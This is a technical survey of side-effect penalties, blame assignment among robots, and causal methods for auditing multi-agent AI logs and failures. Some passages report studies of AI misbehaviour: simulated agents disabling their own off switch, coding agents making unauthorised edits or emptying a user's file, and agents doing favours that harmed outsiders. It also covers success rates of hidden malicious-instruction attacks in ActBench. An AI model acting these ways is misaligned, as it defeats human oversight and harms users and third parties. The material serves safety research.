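The parked robot has the same problem, because doing nothing, for a robot, means standing still. A loses points when it enters the aisle, since the simulation leaves it standing there and B takes the ramp. Once A is in the aisle, parking adds nothing to the penalty. If d counts all changes rather than only losses, A is even penalized for driving out, because B would have behaved differently if A had stayed.

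Side effects are harder to measure when the environment is random. In another example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the person from knocking it over, and should not break the vase itself when the person doesn't. A baseline that averages over both cases can't separate them, so the outcome has to be compared with a counterfactual in which the same random events occur. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

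### Measuring the size of a change

The distance measures in this work come from research on single agents. Most of them use reachability, written R(x; y), which is 1 if the agent is already in state y, falls with the number of steps it needs to get there from x, and is 0 if it can't get there at all. A simple penalty is the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. However, this reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss of reachability over all states:

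d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) × Σ_s max{0, R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s)}

where |S| is the number of states. Breaking more vases makes more states unreachable, so the penalty grows.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which uses a set of arbitrary reward functions instead of states. The penalty is the average change, across these functions, in how much reward the agent could obtain. The reasoning is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. In one simulation with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their own off switch, while agents penalized for any change did not.

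Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reward the agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still carry out other tasks, such as putting flowers in the vase. This again gives the agent a reason to rescue the sushi, since a future task might involve it. By their definition, an interference incentive exists if, with no task to perform, the agent could score higher than it would by following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They therefore count a future task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable under the baseline policy, and prove that this removes the incentive in environments without randomness. In the sushi test, an agent that calculated the reward exactly interfered once per episode without the baseline policy and never with it. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline policy and 0.05 times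 with it.

All these measures concern what the agent itself could still do. A can drive out of the aisle at any time, so parking there barely reduces A's reachability, even if B misses every delivery in the meantime.

### Scoring the effect on other agents

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other agents' prospects to the acting agent's reward. In their basic setting, the acting agent finishes its run and then others act in the world it leaves behind. Its reward at each step is α₁ × r₁, where r₁ is the reward for its own task. At the last step, which ends in state s′, it receives

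α₁ × r₁(s, a, s′) + γ × α₂ × Σ_V P(V) × V(s′)

The value function V gives the total reward another agent can expect from a given state. P(V) is the probability that V is the right one, or the weight given to one of several agents. The factor γ discounts future rewards, and α₁ and α₂ set how much the acting agent cares about itself and about others. The worst-case variant replaces the sum with the lowest V(s′) among value functions with non-zero probability.

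The two versions can lead to different decisions. Suppose the parked robot, A, gains only 1 point of loading time from parking, and its run ends just before B chooses its route. The designer believes that if damage occurs, B loses 2 points with probability 0.9 and 20 points with probability 0.1, an average of 3.8. Parking raises the damage rate by 0.15, so it reduces B's score by 0.15 × 3.8 = 0.57 points on average. With α₁, α₂ and γ all equal to 1, A parks because its gain is larger. The worst-case version assumes that damage takes 20 points from B, so the reduction is 0.15 × 20 = 3 points and A doesn't park.

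For agents that act at the same time, the formula adds the others' expected rewards at every step. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this with two agents that each needed the only key to a factory. When the first agent maximized only its own reward, it left with the key and scored −24, while the other agent scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the other's by 90, so the first agent returned it when α₂ exceeded 1/90. When α₂ exceeded 1, the first agent let the other use the key first, scoring −33 while the other scored −25.

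Like a penalty for damage to B, this reward gives the agent a reason to influence others. In another example, three agents head for an exit, and one of them loses 20 points whenever someone walks through its garden. When the acting agent weights the garden owner's losses ten times as heavily as its own, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third agent to take a longer route. One variant of the reward gives no credit for raising others' prospects above their starting level, so it discourages harm without rewarding help, but it uses the starting state as its baseline.

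The harder requirement is knowing what other agents value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the designer has a probability distribution over value functions, but leave open how to get a realistic one. They also assume that the other agents' policies are fixed, and note that the weights are hard to set because different agents' rewards may be on different scales.

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had earlier suggested a substitute for this knowledge. Their agent uses its own experience to estimate how good it would be to be in the other agent's place. They tested it in a simulation where a robot and a cat could injure each other. Robots that gave less weight to their own interests injured the cat less often, but took longer to learn how to survive. The approach makes sense for dangers that both agents face, such as a fall, but not for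 goals that only one of them has. The robot was also given the cat's location, even when the cat was out of sight.

### Harm that takes several robots

Some side effects don't appear at all when agents act alone. One robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor may leave room for people to pass, while two such robots block it. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, propose a method for such cases called RECON. It has four steps:

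1. Each robot plans its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for the robots' combined behaviour. The monitor needs a model of the side effects, which designers supply or train from human feedback.
3. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, RECON divides it among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again. Its task still comes first, and it uses its share of the penalty to choose among plans that serve the task equally well, or nearly so.

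To divide the penalty, RECON compares the actual state s with each robot's "counterfactual neighbours". These are reachable states that differ from s only in features that the robot controls and that matter for the side effect. In the corridor, the comparison changes what one robot is carrying, but not where it is or what the others are doing. Let R(s) be the joint penalty and R* the largest penalty possible in any state. Robot i's score and its share of the blame are

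b_i = ½ × [R* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′)]

B_i = R(s) × b_i / Σ_j b_j

The minimum is over robot i's counterfactual neighbours s′, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The more a robot could have reduced the penalty, the larger its share of the blame.

### Three robots in a corridor

Suppose A, B and C are in the corridor and the penalty is 10 whenever two or more of them carry large shelves. R* is then 10, and we can ignore ε.

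In the first case, A and B carry large shelves and C carries a small one. If A had carried a small shelf, the penalty would have been zero, so A's score is ½ × (10 + 10 − 0) = 10. B's score is also 10, for the same reason. C could not have reduced the penalty by carrying a different shelf, so its score is ½ × (10 + 10 − 10) = 5. The scores add up to 25, so A and B each get 10 × 10/25 = 4 points of blame and C gets 10 × 5/25 = 2. C gets a fifth of the blame even though it contributed nothing, because the formula includes R* to keep scores from becoming negative, which gives every robot a positive score.

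If all three robots carry large shelves, no single change helps, because two large shelves would still block the corridor. Each robot scores 5 and gets 3.33 points of blame. The comparison showed no difference that could justify this equal split, even though it seems fair. A fourth robot with a small shelf would also score 5, and each of the four would then get 2.5 points of blame.

Difference rewards are an older way of dividing a joint result. Each agent's score is the joint result minus what the result would have been without that agent. With two large shelves, this correctly gives C no blame, but it gives A and B 10 each, which adds up to twice the actual penalty. With three large shelves, removing any one robot leaves the corridor blocked, so no robot gets any blame.

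Rules that consider groups of agents do better here. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent as responsible if it belongs to a group whose behaviour guarantees the outcome, but the rest of the group would not guarantee it without that agent. Two robots with large shelves guarantee a blocked corridor and one does not, so every robot with a large shelf is responsible and a robot with a small shelf never is. The Shapley value also considers every group, and it too assigns no responsibility to C.

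| Rule | A and B carry large shelves, C a small one | All three carry large shelves |
|---|---|---|
| RECON | 4, 4, 2 | 3.33 each |
| Difference rewards | 10, 10, 0 | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 5, 5, 0 | 3.33 each |
| Group responsibility | A and B | All three |

Rustagi and Saisubramanian rejected the Shapley value for large fleets because it takes too much computation. RECON's errors may also matter less in training than they would in an accident report. When all three carry large shelves, RECON gives each of them a reason to change, which difference rewards do not. The drawback is that C may also avoid the corridor when it doesn't need to, though only if another route serves its task about as well.

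### What RECON achieved in tests

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings: underwater robots carrying chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots handling food near garbage bins, and warehouse robots carrying shelves. When half the robots replanned, RECON reduced the penalty more than difference rewards or an adapted version of the considerate method did. RECON was somewhat slower than difference rewards, taking 12.4 minutes instead of 10.0 on problems with 100 warehouse robots and 205 minutes instead of 174 on the kitchen problems.

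They also ran two small wheeled robots on an indoor delivery task, in a layout that made some side effects unavoidable.

| Method | Share of states with a side effect |
|---|---|
| Task only | 40.3% |
| Difference rewards | 38.9% |
| Considerate method, adapted | 46.8% |
| RECON, extended to unseen situations | 10.3% |

The extension in the last row uses machine learning to predict penalties for situations that didn't arise under the robots' original plans. Without it, robots that replan can cause new side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian don't describe giving the other methods the same extension, so it may account for part of the gap on the real robots. But in simulation, RECON did better than the other methods even without it.

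The tests were less demanding than the corridor example in one respect. The simulated penalty grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so removing one robot always reduced it, and the simulations never included a case where no single change helps. In the test with real robots, the penalty applied even when only one robot was in a harmful position, so that test did not isolate joint effects.

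RECON also assumes that one robot's movements never affect another's movements or task reward. It can therefore handle robots that jointly block a corridor for human workers, but not A driving B up the ramp.

### Effects the monitor was not told about

If the monitor's model covers only blocked corridors, RECON will assign no blame when several heavy shelves together crack the floor. Penalties based on reachability don't need a list of harms, but they also apply to harmless changes and can be calculated exactly only in very small worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility to language-model agents. Its method uses scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and penalises actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious baseline action.

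Recent tests of language-model agents mostly use lists of either harms or permissions. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checks for one particular harm in each of 150 programming tasks. In one task, the user wants a script that adds one file to another and doesn't add the same content again on a second run. An agent achieved this by emptying the second file, which the user had not asked it to change. Leading agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without the designated harm. The benchmark uses tasks selected because an earlier agent had caused the harm, so these figures don't describe ordinary work. The 37% could also overstate how often agents did these tasks safely, since an agent that avoids the designated harm but deletes something else still passes.

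*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead lists what the agent may change and counts every other change it makes. Its 201 office tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. Across 11 models, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any change the agent makes before asking the user for clarification. Without those tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. This approach can catch harms nobody foresaw, and it avoids the problem of moving baselines because it counts only the agent's own changes. However, an unauthorised change isn't necessarily harmful.

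It does depend on a complete record of those changes. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, point out that coding agents can edit files with built-in tools that bypass the command line, so a log of commands misses those edits. They recorded both commands and built-in tool use, and compared the files before and after each run. They also found that a test can hide the behaviour it is meant to measure. When they removed a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do, the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0% to 17.1%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the software product built around it.

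Checking each agent's actions against a list of permissions can miss joint effects, because every agent may stay within its own permissions. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave agents separate tasks and normally required a reviewer to approve any change one agent made to another's resources. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents began making changes for each other. Each action was permitted and the agents shared no reward, yet favours by at least three of the models significantly harmed outsiders.

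Checking only the final result can also miss joint effects. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a coding agent that replaced files in a folder it shared with other agents, so the main agent had to reconcile two versions. The finished program still passed its official test.

With software agents, a tester can look for joint effects directly by starting four identical copies of the environment and running both agents, only the first, only the second, and neither. If D is the amount of damage in each case, the joint effect is

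D(both) − D(first only) − D(second only) + D(neither)

For two robots with large shelves in the corridor, this is 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10. The number of combinations doubles with each added agent, so for a large team the tester might run each agent alone and then all together. This would show that a joint effect exists, but not which agents it requires.

Researchers can check pairs of code changes for clashes after the fact. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports on pairs of proposed changes that coding agents had open at the same time in the same project. Clashes occurred in 41.7% of pairs from different agents and 19.8% of pairs from the same agent. The sample deliberately overrepresented pairs from different agents, so its overall clash rate doesn't apply to projects in general. In the 60 projects that had both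 kinds of pair, the rates were 43.3% and 28.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The data therefore don't establish that mixing different agents causes more clashes.

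## Finding influence in records when no experiment is possible

The figures on clashing code changes came from records of finished work, and an auditor often has only such records. The agents may belong to another company, the accident may be too dangerous to repeat, or the versions involved may no longer run. A log can show what happened, in what order, and how often two things occurred together. To conclude that one agent influenced another, the auditor has to add an assumption about why the agents acted as they did.

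### Adjusting for a cause in the log

Suppose busy and quiet days are equally common in the warehouse. On busy days, damage to B is 0.05 above the average rates of 0.22 and 0.07, and on quiet days it is 0.05 below them. A parks on 90% of busy days and 10% of quiet ones. With one encounter a day, a typical log of 1,000 days gives these damage rates:

| | A parks | A doesn't park |
|---|---|---|
| Busy day | 0.27 (450 days) | 0.12 (50 days) |
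| Quiet day | 0.17 (50 days) | 0.02 (450 days) |

An auditor who ignores demand finds

A parks: 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.26

A doesn't park: 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.03

The raw difference is 0.23, but parking raises damage by only 0.15. The other 0.08 arises because A parks mostly on days that are dangerous anyway.

Adjustment removes this excess by weighting each type of day by how common it is overall, instead of how common it is among the days when A parked:

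P(damage | do(a)) = Σ_z P(damage | a, z) × P(z)

Here z is the type of day. The rates become 0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.22 and 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.07, a difference of 0.15. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) explains the general rule behind the formula. The probability of a whole record is a product with one factor per variable, and do(a) deletes the factor for A's own choice, which includes A's tendency to park on busy days.

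Adjustment assumes that the log contains enough information to account for every common cause. It also needs both actions to occur on every type of day. If A parked on all busy days and no quiet ones, we couldn't separate the effect of parking from the effect of demand using the log. Even in this example, the estimate relies heavily on the two groups of 50 days, so its margin of error is about 0.07. A randomised test of the same length would have a margin of about 0.04.

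Adjusting for the wrong variable can hide a real effect. If the auditor compares only runs in which B took the same route, parking seems to add 0.05 to the risk in the aisle and nothing on the ramp. This comparison leaves out the damage that A causes by sending B up the ramp.

Logs from teams of language models have the same problems. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe a router that sends harder queries to a larger model, which makes the larger model look worse than it is. Query difficulty, the type of user and the routing rule can all confound a log of agents working together. When the recorded context is pages of text, there are too many possible cases to list in a table, so they recommend double machine learning. One model predicts the action from the context, another predicts the outcome from the context, and the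 analyst then relates the unpredicted part of the action to the unpredicted part of the outcome. This handles complicated contexts, but it can't adjust for a common cause that nobody recorded. In long runs, an early action also changes what later agents see, so the same variable can be both part of that action's effect and a common cause of later events.

### Similar agents that never interact

In many logs, the most important common cause is the model itself, because agents with the same weights and prompt tend to misbehave in the same situations. Suppose two agents work on the same tasks without any contact, and half of the tasks are tempting. Each agent cheats on 60% of the tempting tasks and never on the rest. When the first agent cheats, the task must be tempting, so the second cheats with probability 0.6. When the first doesn't cheat, the second cheats with probability of about 0.17.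 The second agent's cheating rate is therefore 43 percentage points higher when the first cheats, even though neither agent influences the other.

If one agent changes its behaviour before another, that doesn't prove the first influenced the second, because a shared cause can affect them at different times. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students who move to a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants then replace the grocery store and the gym. One student gains weight at once and the other only months later, so the second seems to have picked up the habit from the first. Similarly, if a company changes the prompt for all its agents, those that run every hour will change their behaviour before those that run once a day. Ogburn notes that comparing individuals within the same community removes this kind of confounding if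 the analyst knows the communities. Auditors of software agents have an advantage over sociologists here because they can often look up which agents had the same prompt.

Shalizi and Thomas proved that this problem is general. If Ian and Joey are friends, Joey's past behaviour gives information about his hidden traits, and those traits give information about Ian's. Ian's traits help predict what Ian will do next, so Joey's past predicts Ian's future even if neither influences the other. The same holds for agents when whoever assembles a team, including the agents themselves, chooses teammates by traits that the log leaves out.

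One popular test for influence uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey, whereas similarity should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people with no influence at all and still found this asymmetry in about 77% of 5,000 runs, when an unbiased test would find it in about half. It arose because people tended to name friends with typical traits.

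An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and attribute the effects of influence to individual traits. In another of their simulations, people copied their neighbours' choices at random, and similar people were more often neighbours. Choices then became associated with traits that had no effect on them. An auditor could likewise blame a model for a habit that actually spread within the teams using it.

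Shalizi and Thomas mention a more promising comparison, by Elwert and Christakis, which uses a third person who is equally similar to Ian but can't have influenced him. An auditor of agents could similarly compare B's resemblance to its teammate with its resemblance to an outsider that has the same model, prompt and type of task. If B resembles the teammate more, that suggests influence, as long as the outsider is otherwise as similar to B as the teammate is.

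Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, analysed about 18 weeks of records from 42 forums on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Posts became more alike in 23 forums, significantly so in 12. The cause seems to have been which agents joined and stayed, rather than agents influencing each other. Newcomers tended to choose forums whose language already resembled their own, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer, while agents that stayed a long time did not converge. The agents seem to have had no lasting memory of earlier discussions, so the result may not apply to agents that have one.

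*MoltNet* (2026) reports that hostile early posts on the same site increase conflict in later replies. However, a divisive topic could provoke both the hostile posts and the later conflict. Varying the early posts while keeping the topic fixed would distinguish the two explanations.

### Natural experiments

Sometimes an outside event changes one agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a software fault, unconnected with demand, raises A's chance of parking from 40% to 80% on the days it occurs. Damage to B is 0.13 on ordinary days and 0.19 on days with the fault. Dividing the change in damage by the change in parking gives

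(0.19 − 0.13) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.15

The auditor can do this calculation without a record of demand, but the fault must affect B only through A's parking. If the same fault also disturbs B's steering, the estimated effect of parking will include damage that parking didn't cause.

Moltbook's shutdown after a security breach provided a looser natural experiment. The site went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so people had to reconnect their agents by hand. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used this to check a method for telling whether a person was prompting an agent. Agents on an automatic schedule should post at more regular intervals than agents that people prompt. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8% had clearly irregular timing and 15.3% had regular timing. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7%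 were irregular, as one would expect if their owners were watching the site.

One weakness of the check is that the shutdown left a gap of at least 44 hours in the record of every account that posted both before and after it. Unless the calculation excludes this gap, the account's timing looks irregular. The shutdown also affected all agents at once, so researchers can't use it to determine how any one of them influenced another. Still, every study of the site has to consider possible human prompting, because if the owners of two agents read the same news and prompted both to write about it, the agents would seem to influence each other.

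### Measures based on time lags

When no natural experiment is available, researchers often ask whether one agent's past helps to predict another's future. The standard measure is transfer entropy, which *Measuring Information Transfer* introduced to separate information that two systems exchange from information they share through a common history or common inputs. For the actions of A and B, it is

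T(A→B) = Σ p(b′, b, a) × ln[ p(b′ | b, a) / p(b′ | b) ]

where a and b are the agents' current actions and b′ is B's next action. The value is zero if knowing A's action adds nothing to what B's own last action already reveals about its next one. The formula resembles the influence score of Jaques and colleagues, but its probabilities come from a record of what happened to occur together.

Hidden common causes can mislead an analysis of records. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that when a source reaches one process sooner than another, the delay looks like transfer from the first process to the second. If news of a spilled pallet reaches agent A at 9:00 and agent B at 9:05, A will seem to influence B.

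The measure can also miss real influence. Suppose A and a third robot, C, each park at random half the time, and B takes the ramp only when exactly one of them is parked. Moving A always changes B's route, yet the transfer entropy from A to B is zero because A's position alone does not help predict what B will do. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues more generally that transfer entropy can overestimate information flow, underestimate influence, and misrepresent which parts of a network affect which.

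Learning can also make the usual test for influence report it where there is none. The test compares the transfer entropy between two agents' records with its value after one record is shuffled, and it should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) applied the test to pairs of agents from separate training runs, which could not have influenced each other. They tested 2,000 pairs in each of two games, and the test reported influence in 100% of the pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other.

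The cause was a trend that all the agents shared. They began by acting at random and did so less and less as training went on. A varied stretch of A's record therefore indicates an early stage of training, when B's actions were varied too. Shuffling A's whole record destroys this clue, so the real pair always looks more closely connected than the shuffled ones. Papadopoulos and Psannis compared several remedies:

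| Treatment of the records | False alarms, social dilemma | False alarms, coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.95% |
| Shift one record in time instead of shuffling it | 100% | 98.2% |
| Drop the rounds before exploration settled | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Condition on the stage of training | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffle only within short blocks of training | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Shuffling within blocks works best because it keeps the trend and breaks only the round-by-round connection. When Papadopoulos and Psannis added weak links of known strength to the social dilemma records, block shuffling detected 82.5% of them, compared with 58.0% for conditioning on the stage of training. But when four agents learned together in each social dilemma run, the false-alarm rate rose to 9.8% for block shuffling, 8.2% for dropping the early rounds and about 20% for conditioning. Even at a false-alarm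 rate of 5%, testing all 380 ordered pairs in a team of 20 agents would produce about 19 false alarms if no agent influenced any other.

Agents can also appear connected because they react to the same feedback. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes an experiment in which groups of ten language models guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents never communicated and learned only whether the total was too high or too low, but their guesses were strongly connected over time. Each guess affects the others through the total, but the total is also an input all the agents share, so a lag measure picks up both effects. Riedl shuffled the records in different ways to separate stable roles from moment-to-moment coordination, and claimed no causal direction beyond the order of events.

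### Learning the causal graph from trajectories

Causal discovery is the attempt to recover the whole causal graph from data. The PC algorithm, a common method, starts by linking every pair of variables. It deletes a link if the two variables are independent, or are independent given some of the other variables. The pattern of deletions determines the direction of some of the remaining links.

In its basic form, the algorithm assumes that the records include every common cause, that no effects cancel exactly, and that the cases are independent. Teams of agents can violate all of these assumptions. For example, if the ramp's damage rate were about 0.036, the two effects of parking would cancel out, and the algorithm would delete the link between parking and damage. The algorithm also cannot determine the direction of some arrows, however much data it has. Kaddour and colleagues give an example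 with rain, a lawn sprinkler and slippery pavement, in which a graph that makes slipperiness a cause of rain fits the records just as well as one that makes rain a cause of slipperiness.

Briglia and colleagues used the PC algorithm to learn the separate models with which their system filters each agent's actions. The three tasks were navigating to separate goals, circling a target as a flock, and letting another agent pass in a narrow corridor. Compared with the ordinary versions of three learning algorithms, the overall scores changed as follows:

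| Learning algorithm | Navigation | Flocking | Giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Better | Worse | Worse |
| VDN, which splits a shared reward among agents | Little change or worse | Better | Better |
| QMIX, the most collaborative of the three | Little change or worse | Better | Better |

The ordinary versions already scored close to the maximum, so there was little room for improvement. The gain most relevant to safety was in the flocking task, where QMIX with the causal filter had fewer collision penalties. The worst result came from independent learners in the corridor, the task that required the most cooperation. Briglia and colleagues suspect that most of the failures occurred because each agent's graph ignored the other agents.

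These scores are weak evidence of whether the graphs were right. Briglia and colleagues had no correct graphs to compare them with, and acknowledge that errors in the graphs may explain some of the poor results. They also had better data than an auditor would. Their agents acted at random during data collection, so no hidden cause could have affected both an agent's choice and the result. Discovery is harder with an ordinary log, because the agents in it did not choose their actions at random.

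### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Suppose nobody recorded demand, so the auditor has only the raw difference of 0.23. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unrecorded common cause would have to be to change the conclusion. If a hidden condition raises the damage rate by γ whatever A does, and is more common by δ when A parks, then

raw difference = true effect + γ × δ

Higher demand makes the damage rate 0.10 higher on busy days than on quiet days. Busy days make up 90% of the days when A parks and 10% of the days when it doesn't, so the bias is 0.10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08, as before.

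Even without knowing about demand, the auditor can calculate how much a hidden condition would have to raise the damage rate to account for the whole 0.23. Since δ can't exceed 1, the increase would have to be at least 0.23. If δ is 0.8, it would have to be about 0.29, nearly three times the increase from demand. The warehouse staff may be confident that no such condition adds more than 0.15 and that δ is at most 0.8. If they are right, the effect of parking is at least 0.23 − (0.15 × 0.8) = 0.11. The calculation can't establish whether they are right, but it makes their assumptions specific enough to dispute.

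Frauen and colleagues also recommend partial identification, which means reporting the range of answers that the data allow. With no assumptions about hidden causes, the range is very wide. A parked on half of all days, and nobody knows what would have happened each day if it had done the opposite. The damage rate could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.63 with parking and from 0.015 to 0.515 without it, so the effect lies between −0.385 and 0.615. For two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, this range always has a width of 1 and so always includes zero, which means that nobody can conclude from a log that parking is harmful without making some assumption.

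An auditor can also check for a hidden cause by examining an outcome that parking can't affect. Suppose B makes a similar trip every morning before A arrives, with a damage rate of 0.12 on busy days and 0.02 on quiet ones. The morning rate is 0.11 on days when A later parks and 0.03 on other days. A can't have caused damage hours before it parked, so the gap of 0.08 must come from something else that differs between those days. Here the gap exactly equals the bias, because demand adds the same risk to both trips.

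### The ActBench measurement

The way researchers select cases for a dataset can also create a misleading pattern. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found an example in ActBench, a benchmark of 300 task pairs, each with a harmless version and a version containing a hidden malicious instruction. They asked whether agents are more likely to act unsafely when the instruction arrives in a reply from an online service than when it is in a local source, such as a file, the agent's memory or a tool's description.

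The attack succeeded about as often in runs with a service reply (57.9%) as in runs with a local source (56.5%). After adjustment for the type of risk and the method of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), where 1 would mean no difference. Service replies were involved in 84.9% of the 9,199 successful runs because the benchmark's designers had used them in a similar share of the tasks, 225 of the 266 task pairs (84.6%) whose source the researchers could classify. In the same way, if A is parked on 85% of all runs, about 85% of accidents will happen with A parked even if parking is harmless.

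The interval is wide enough to include a real difference in either direction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried narrowing the comparison to runs in which they could find the point where the agent first met the malicious text. Among these runs, attacks through local sources succeeded more often, at 65.8% compared with 58.5% for service replies. However, the researchers could find that point in 96.7% of the runs with service replies but only 69.3% of those with local sources, and many of the excluded runs also ended in unsafe actions. In versions of the tasks without an attack, agents failed 13.5% of those built around service replies and 8.8% of those built around local sources, so the two sets of tasks differed in some way other than the source of the attack.

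### What to log

These analyses need more than a list of actions and accidents. A useful log would contain:

- **Everything each agent could see when it acted.** A language model with fixed weights chooses its output from its context and random sampling. If the log holds the complete context and the sampling is independent of everything else, no hidden cause can affect both the choice and the outcome.
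- **The probability of the action chosen.** Contexts rarely repeat exactly, but an analyst can weight each case by one divided by its probability. In the warehouse log, this gives (450 × 0.27 / 0.9 + 50 × 0.17 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.22, the correct rate with parking, even if nobody recorded demand.
- **Versions of the model and prompt, and the stage of training.** The analyst needs these to find similar agents that had no contact, and to shuffle records within blocks of training.
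- **Which agent read which message, and when.** All the times should come from one clock. A record that A sent a message doesn't show that B had read it before acting.
- **Runs in which nothing went wrong.** A collection of failures can't show how often the same conditions were harmless.
- **The random numbers behind each choice.** Mahale recommends recording them so that an analyst can tell a step with no influence from one whose effects cancelled out. They also matter for replay, since Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restored runs could diverge from the original without them.

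The law requires much less. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but in July 2026 the EU postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Mahale points out that the Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Companies must keep the technical description of a high-risk system for ten years but may delete its logs after six months, unless other rules require them to keep the logs longer. When several companies' services work together, no single company has to hold the whole record.

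## Tracing a failure by replaying it with one thing changed

If the agents can run again, a developer can replay a failure as well as read the log. To do this, the developer restores a recorded run to some point before the failure, usually changes one thing, and lets the agents continue. Most research on replay concerns language-model agents and starts with failure attribution, the task of identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step.

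### Finding the faulty step by reading

The goal is usually to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents that had to count the films common to two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in that table, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six.

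Who&When (Zhang et al., 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the decisive step in a failed run. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The definition of a decisive error is counterfactual, but the labels are human judgements. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which follows Who&When's labelling practice, reports that its annotators read the transcript and don't have to test the correction.

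Models that read these transcripts did badly at first. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best original scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for the failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. Step accuracy fell from an average of around 15% on runs of ten steps to close to zero on runs of nearly 100, according to *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

The newest methods do much better. DeFA has a model work out which steps used content from which earlier ones, list the suspicious steps, and trace where each error came from and what later steps did with it. The model then picks the decisive step. Nothing runs again. Deng and colleagues compared this with a single reading of the whole transcript, using three recent models:

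| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step (300 text runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 14.7–17.9% | 60.9–72.8% | 68.3–71.7% |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7% | 69.0–71.7% | 76.3–80.3% |

On Who&When, a single reading came within three steps of the error about as often as DeFA did, but it rarely identified the exact step. When agents take turns, being one step off can mean blaming the wrong agent.

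The scores in the last column come from *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failures released in July 2026. *Who&When Pro* created each failure by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then injecting an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the set includes only cases in which the error turned success into failure, so the labels are based on interventions rather than opinions.

However, injected errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step alone, so it can't check one step against another. It still found the faulty step in 100% and 95.2% of runs in two of the eight text systems in Who&When Pro. In the first of these systems, the agent's written reasoning stops after the injected error, so always choosing the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time.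 Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels learned this pattern. They scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no such training, scored only 56% to 59%, but they didn't depend on where the reasoning stopped.

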